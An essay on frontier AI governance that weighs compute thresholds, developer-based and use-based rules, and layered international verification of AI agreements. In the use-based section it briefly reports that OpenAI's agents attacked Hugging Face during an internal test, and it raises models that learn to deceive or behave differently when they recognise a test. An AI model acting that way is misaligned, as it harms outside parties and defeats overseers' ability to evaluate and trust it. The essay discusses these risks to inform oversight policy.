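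| | 3 times a year | Chips | 6 times a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 540 |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 |

At the faster rate, a developer two years from now could reproduce today's capability with one thirty-sixth of the computing power set as the EU's threshold. The 90 chips would fit in a site too small for satellites to pick out. The real rate is uncertain and probably differs between capabilities, but even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

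Training compute has also become a less complete measure of what developers spend on a model's abilities. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for all training after pretraining, and xAI claimed that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 matched the scale of pretraining. A rule that counts only pretraining now leaves out much more than it did in 2024.

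A developer can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time for each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains are limited, since an older model may not make good use of 100,000 times as much computing. Counting inference toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how people used the model after its release. The paper suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one for some other systems.

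Even training compute is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs, or the compute another model used to write training data. If an AI system designs a more efficient successor, should the successor's total include the first system's compute? Different states could give different answers, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

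A fixed threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10²⁶. A regulator could have far more models to examine and still miss a dangerous one trained with compute below the threshold.

### What defenders of thresholds reply

Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker's criticism overlooks the limited role they give thresholds, which is to select models for further testing. The threshold can select some harmless models because the later tests will clear them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that cost and compute may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well. If the law requires only registration, wrongly selecting a model leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

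Missing a dangerous model is more serious. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in them first. GPT-5 weakens that argument but doesn't overturn it, because a model can use less compute than its predecessor and still be above 10²⁵ FLOP. The argument also covers only the first appearance of a danger. Two years later, many more developers may be able to reproduce it, so the regulator needs to use what it learned from the first model before then.

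Developers can't easily avoid a threshold by training less. Heim and Koessler point out that, with the methods available at any one time, cutting compute also makes the model less capable. Better counting rules would close some of the remaining gaps. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that developers count discarded branches of training, repeated computation and the teacher models used in distillation, and it allows reasonable estimates.

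Governments can also change the threshold, although it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. They might raise it if tests show that models just above it are harmless, or if hundreds of small developers cross it. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with several measures of performance. This would keep the list of covered models short. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be on the list, and a model could drop off it because others had become more dangerous.

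These replies are good enough for a regulator that wants to know whom to question. They help much less with a treaty that bans training above a certain size, because the limit itself has to separate safe training from unsafe. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that set such a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take only 10²⁴ in just under four years.

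### Starting with the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, which is few enough that a regulator could get to know them well.

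They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs separately because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a badly run bank's products can become dangerous overnight. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to vet its staff or let a foreign government steal an important training method, and no test of a model would reveal either. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that does.

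Basing the law on spending also avoids a bad incentive. If the law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. And accountants already know how to audit spending.

The main weakness is that a small firm could have a capable model and still fall below the spending trigger. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company that spent 100 million dollars a year, a tenth of the trigger, could pay for several runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute, but a lower figure would cover more start-ups, which the two want to spare. Their definition of the relevant research also depends on whether a company is aiming for abilities comparable to human thought. Companies could argue about which salaries and experiments count, much as they can argue about FLOP.

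Open weights cause a different problem, because almost nobody who modifies a published model will spend the billion dollars that would bring them under the rule. The rule wouldn't cover the hospital's vendor or a foreign developer with no business in the country, even if people there downloaded that developer's models every day. Supervising large firms can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous model and give others time to prepare, but can't control the model once it has spread.

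Even after choosing the right firms, a proposal must specify what they have to do. The advocacy group ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law on frontier developers requires their safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill under which licensed auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, though the bill's text did not yet require the company to follow their advice.

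The US government is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, according to Lawfare. Frontier developers would have to belong to it, and its rules would have the force of law. Critics fear that the industry would control it. Lawfare answers that a government agency should supervise the organisation, and that members should be able to appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

### Starting with the use

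A language model error that would be fatal in a prescription may be harmless in a memo. For this reason, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will attach duties to particular uses. Heim and Koessler support such rules alongside compute thresholds. They say that discrimination in education, hiring and public services depends heavily on how an organisation applies a model, and that most legal requirements for AI should not depend on training compute at all.

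Rules on use also cover the small firms and open models that the other triggers miss. If the hospital's chatbot counts as high-risk, the rules apply even though the vendor is small and the base model was free to download. The regulator can examine the finished system in the hospital, with its filters and document search, and test whether it gives the right doses.

But some harm comes before anyone uses a model for a regulated purpose. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A spy could steal a model before its release, and a criminal who runs a copy at home will not register it as high-risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive would arise in training, and that a customer would have little chance of detecting it. The hospital could check answers to ordinary questions about doses, but it could hardly investigate whether the base model behaves differently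 when it recognises a test.

Rules on use can also burden far more people than rules on developers. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were considering until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have needed to write both before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is an opponent's reading of one broadly worded bill. A law with a short list of dangerous uses could avoid the problem, although more new uses will fall outside a shorter list.

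### Using several layers at once

For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification rather than a single first check. The layers are meant to support one another, so that a state would have to defeat several to hide a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) takes a similar approach. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its proposals include on-site inspectors, a register of chip locations, satellite searches and protection for whistleblowers.

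Suppose three checks each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. The difficulty is that checks can fail together. A secret data centre would defeat chip logs, network taps and power sensors all at once, because nobody would have installed the equipment there or collected the logs. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals pay more attention to monitored sites than to finding hidden ones or stopping new chips from reaching them. Adding a fourth sensor to a declared data centre would do nothing about this.

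Layers also take money and time to build. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could start with simple methods, such as placing inspectors in laboratories and data centres to work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. This would make a large secret run at a known site very difficult, but it would also require rival governments to let each other's inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

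### What to fund first

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The following month, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They are unsure whether slowing this research would be wise, but think the tools for doing so are worth preparing.

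The Institute for Progress report says that the United States could probably enforce rules on its own companies today by threatening legal action, without new technology. Enforcing an agreement with China would be harder. Without better tools, governments might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, so an attempt to slow one dangerous kind of research could stop everything. Barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, by the report's optimistic count.

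The report's main proposal is a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models. The consortium would:

- lend hardware to researchers, since a single rack of the newest AI servers can cost more than 3 million dollars and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions;
- offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a chip's work from power readings or producing cryptographic proofs faster;
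- build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and invite intelligence agencies to try to cheat it.

There would also be a larger contest, in which each team would receive a cluster using less than a megawatt and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would compete for prizes by breaking the agreements undetected or proving that another team had broken them. This would test the methods against opponents who could adapt.

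The Institute for Progress also wants the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, to build working prototypes. The precedent is Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the nuclear test ban of 1963. Under the institute's plan, intelligence agencies would look for foreign data centres without waiting for an agreement. Baker and colleagues have similar technical priorities, including small clusters that both sides trust and attempts by outside teams to break the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips will decide whether verification succeeds, but they don't recommend spending all the money on it, since progress on the other problems may be easier.

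### Exposed secrets and concentrated power

Some objections would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. A device that records traffic between chips might help a rival steal a model, and a register of every large data centre would help an enemy choose targets.

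A recent trial suggests that secrecy can be managed in some kinds of test. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. The test used confidential computing on Google's computers, with code both sides had approved, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It went further than earlier trials with small systems because it tested a commercial model. But the test covered a finished model on its developer's own machines, and checking a training run would involve much more data and more valuable secrets.

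Concentrated power is harder to prevent by technical means. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, which would let an authority disable chips remotely. Whoever controlled the switches could use them against a commercial competitor or a political opponent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action and limiting verification to very large uses of compute. The limit on verification will be harder to keep if a treaty has to control smaller runs. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, reject any measure likely to create a regulator that a few companies could use to entrench themselves.

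Governments can misuse oversight as well. ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration has been regularly blocking releases of frontier models under unspecified criteria. If so, more accurate information about developers would give officials more control over them without making the officials' decisions easier to challenge. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would do more to address this problem than better sensors.
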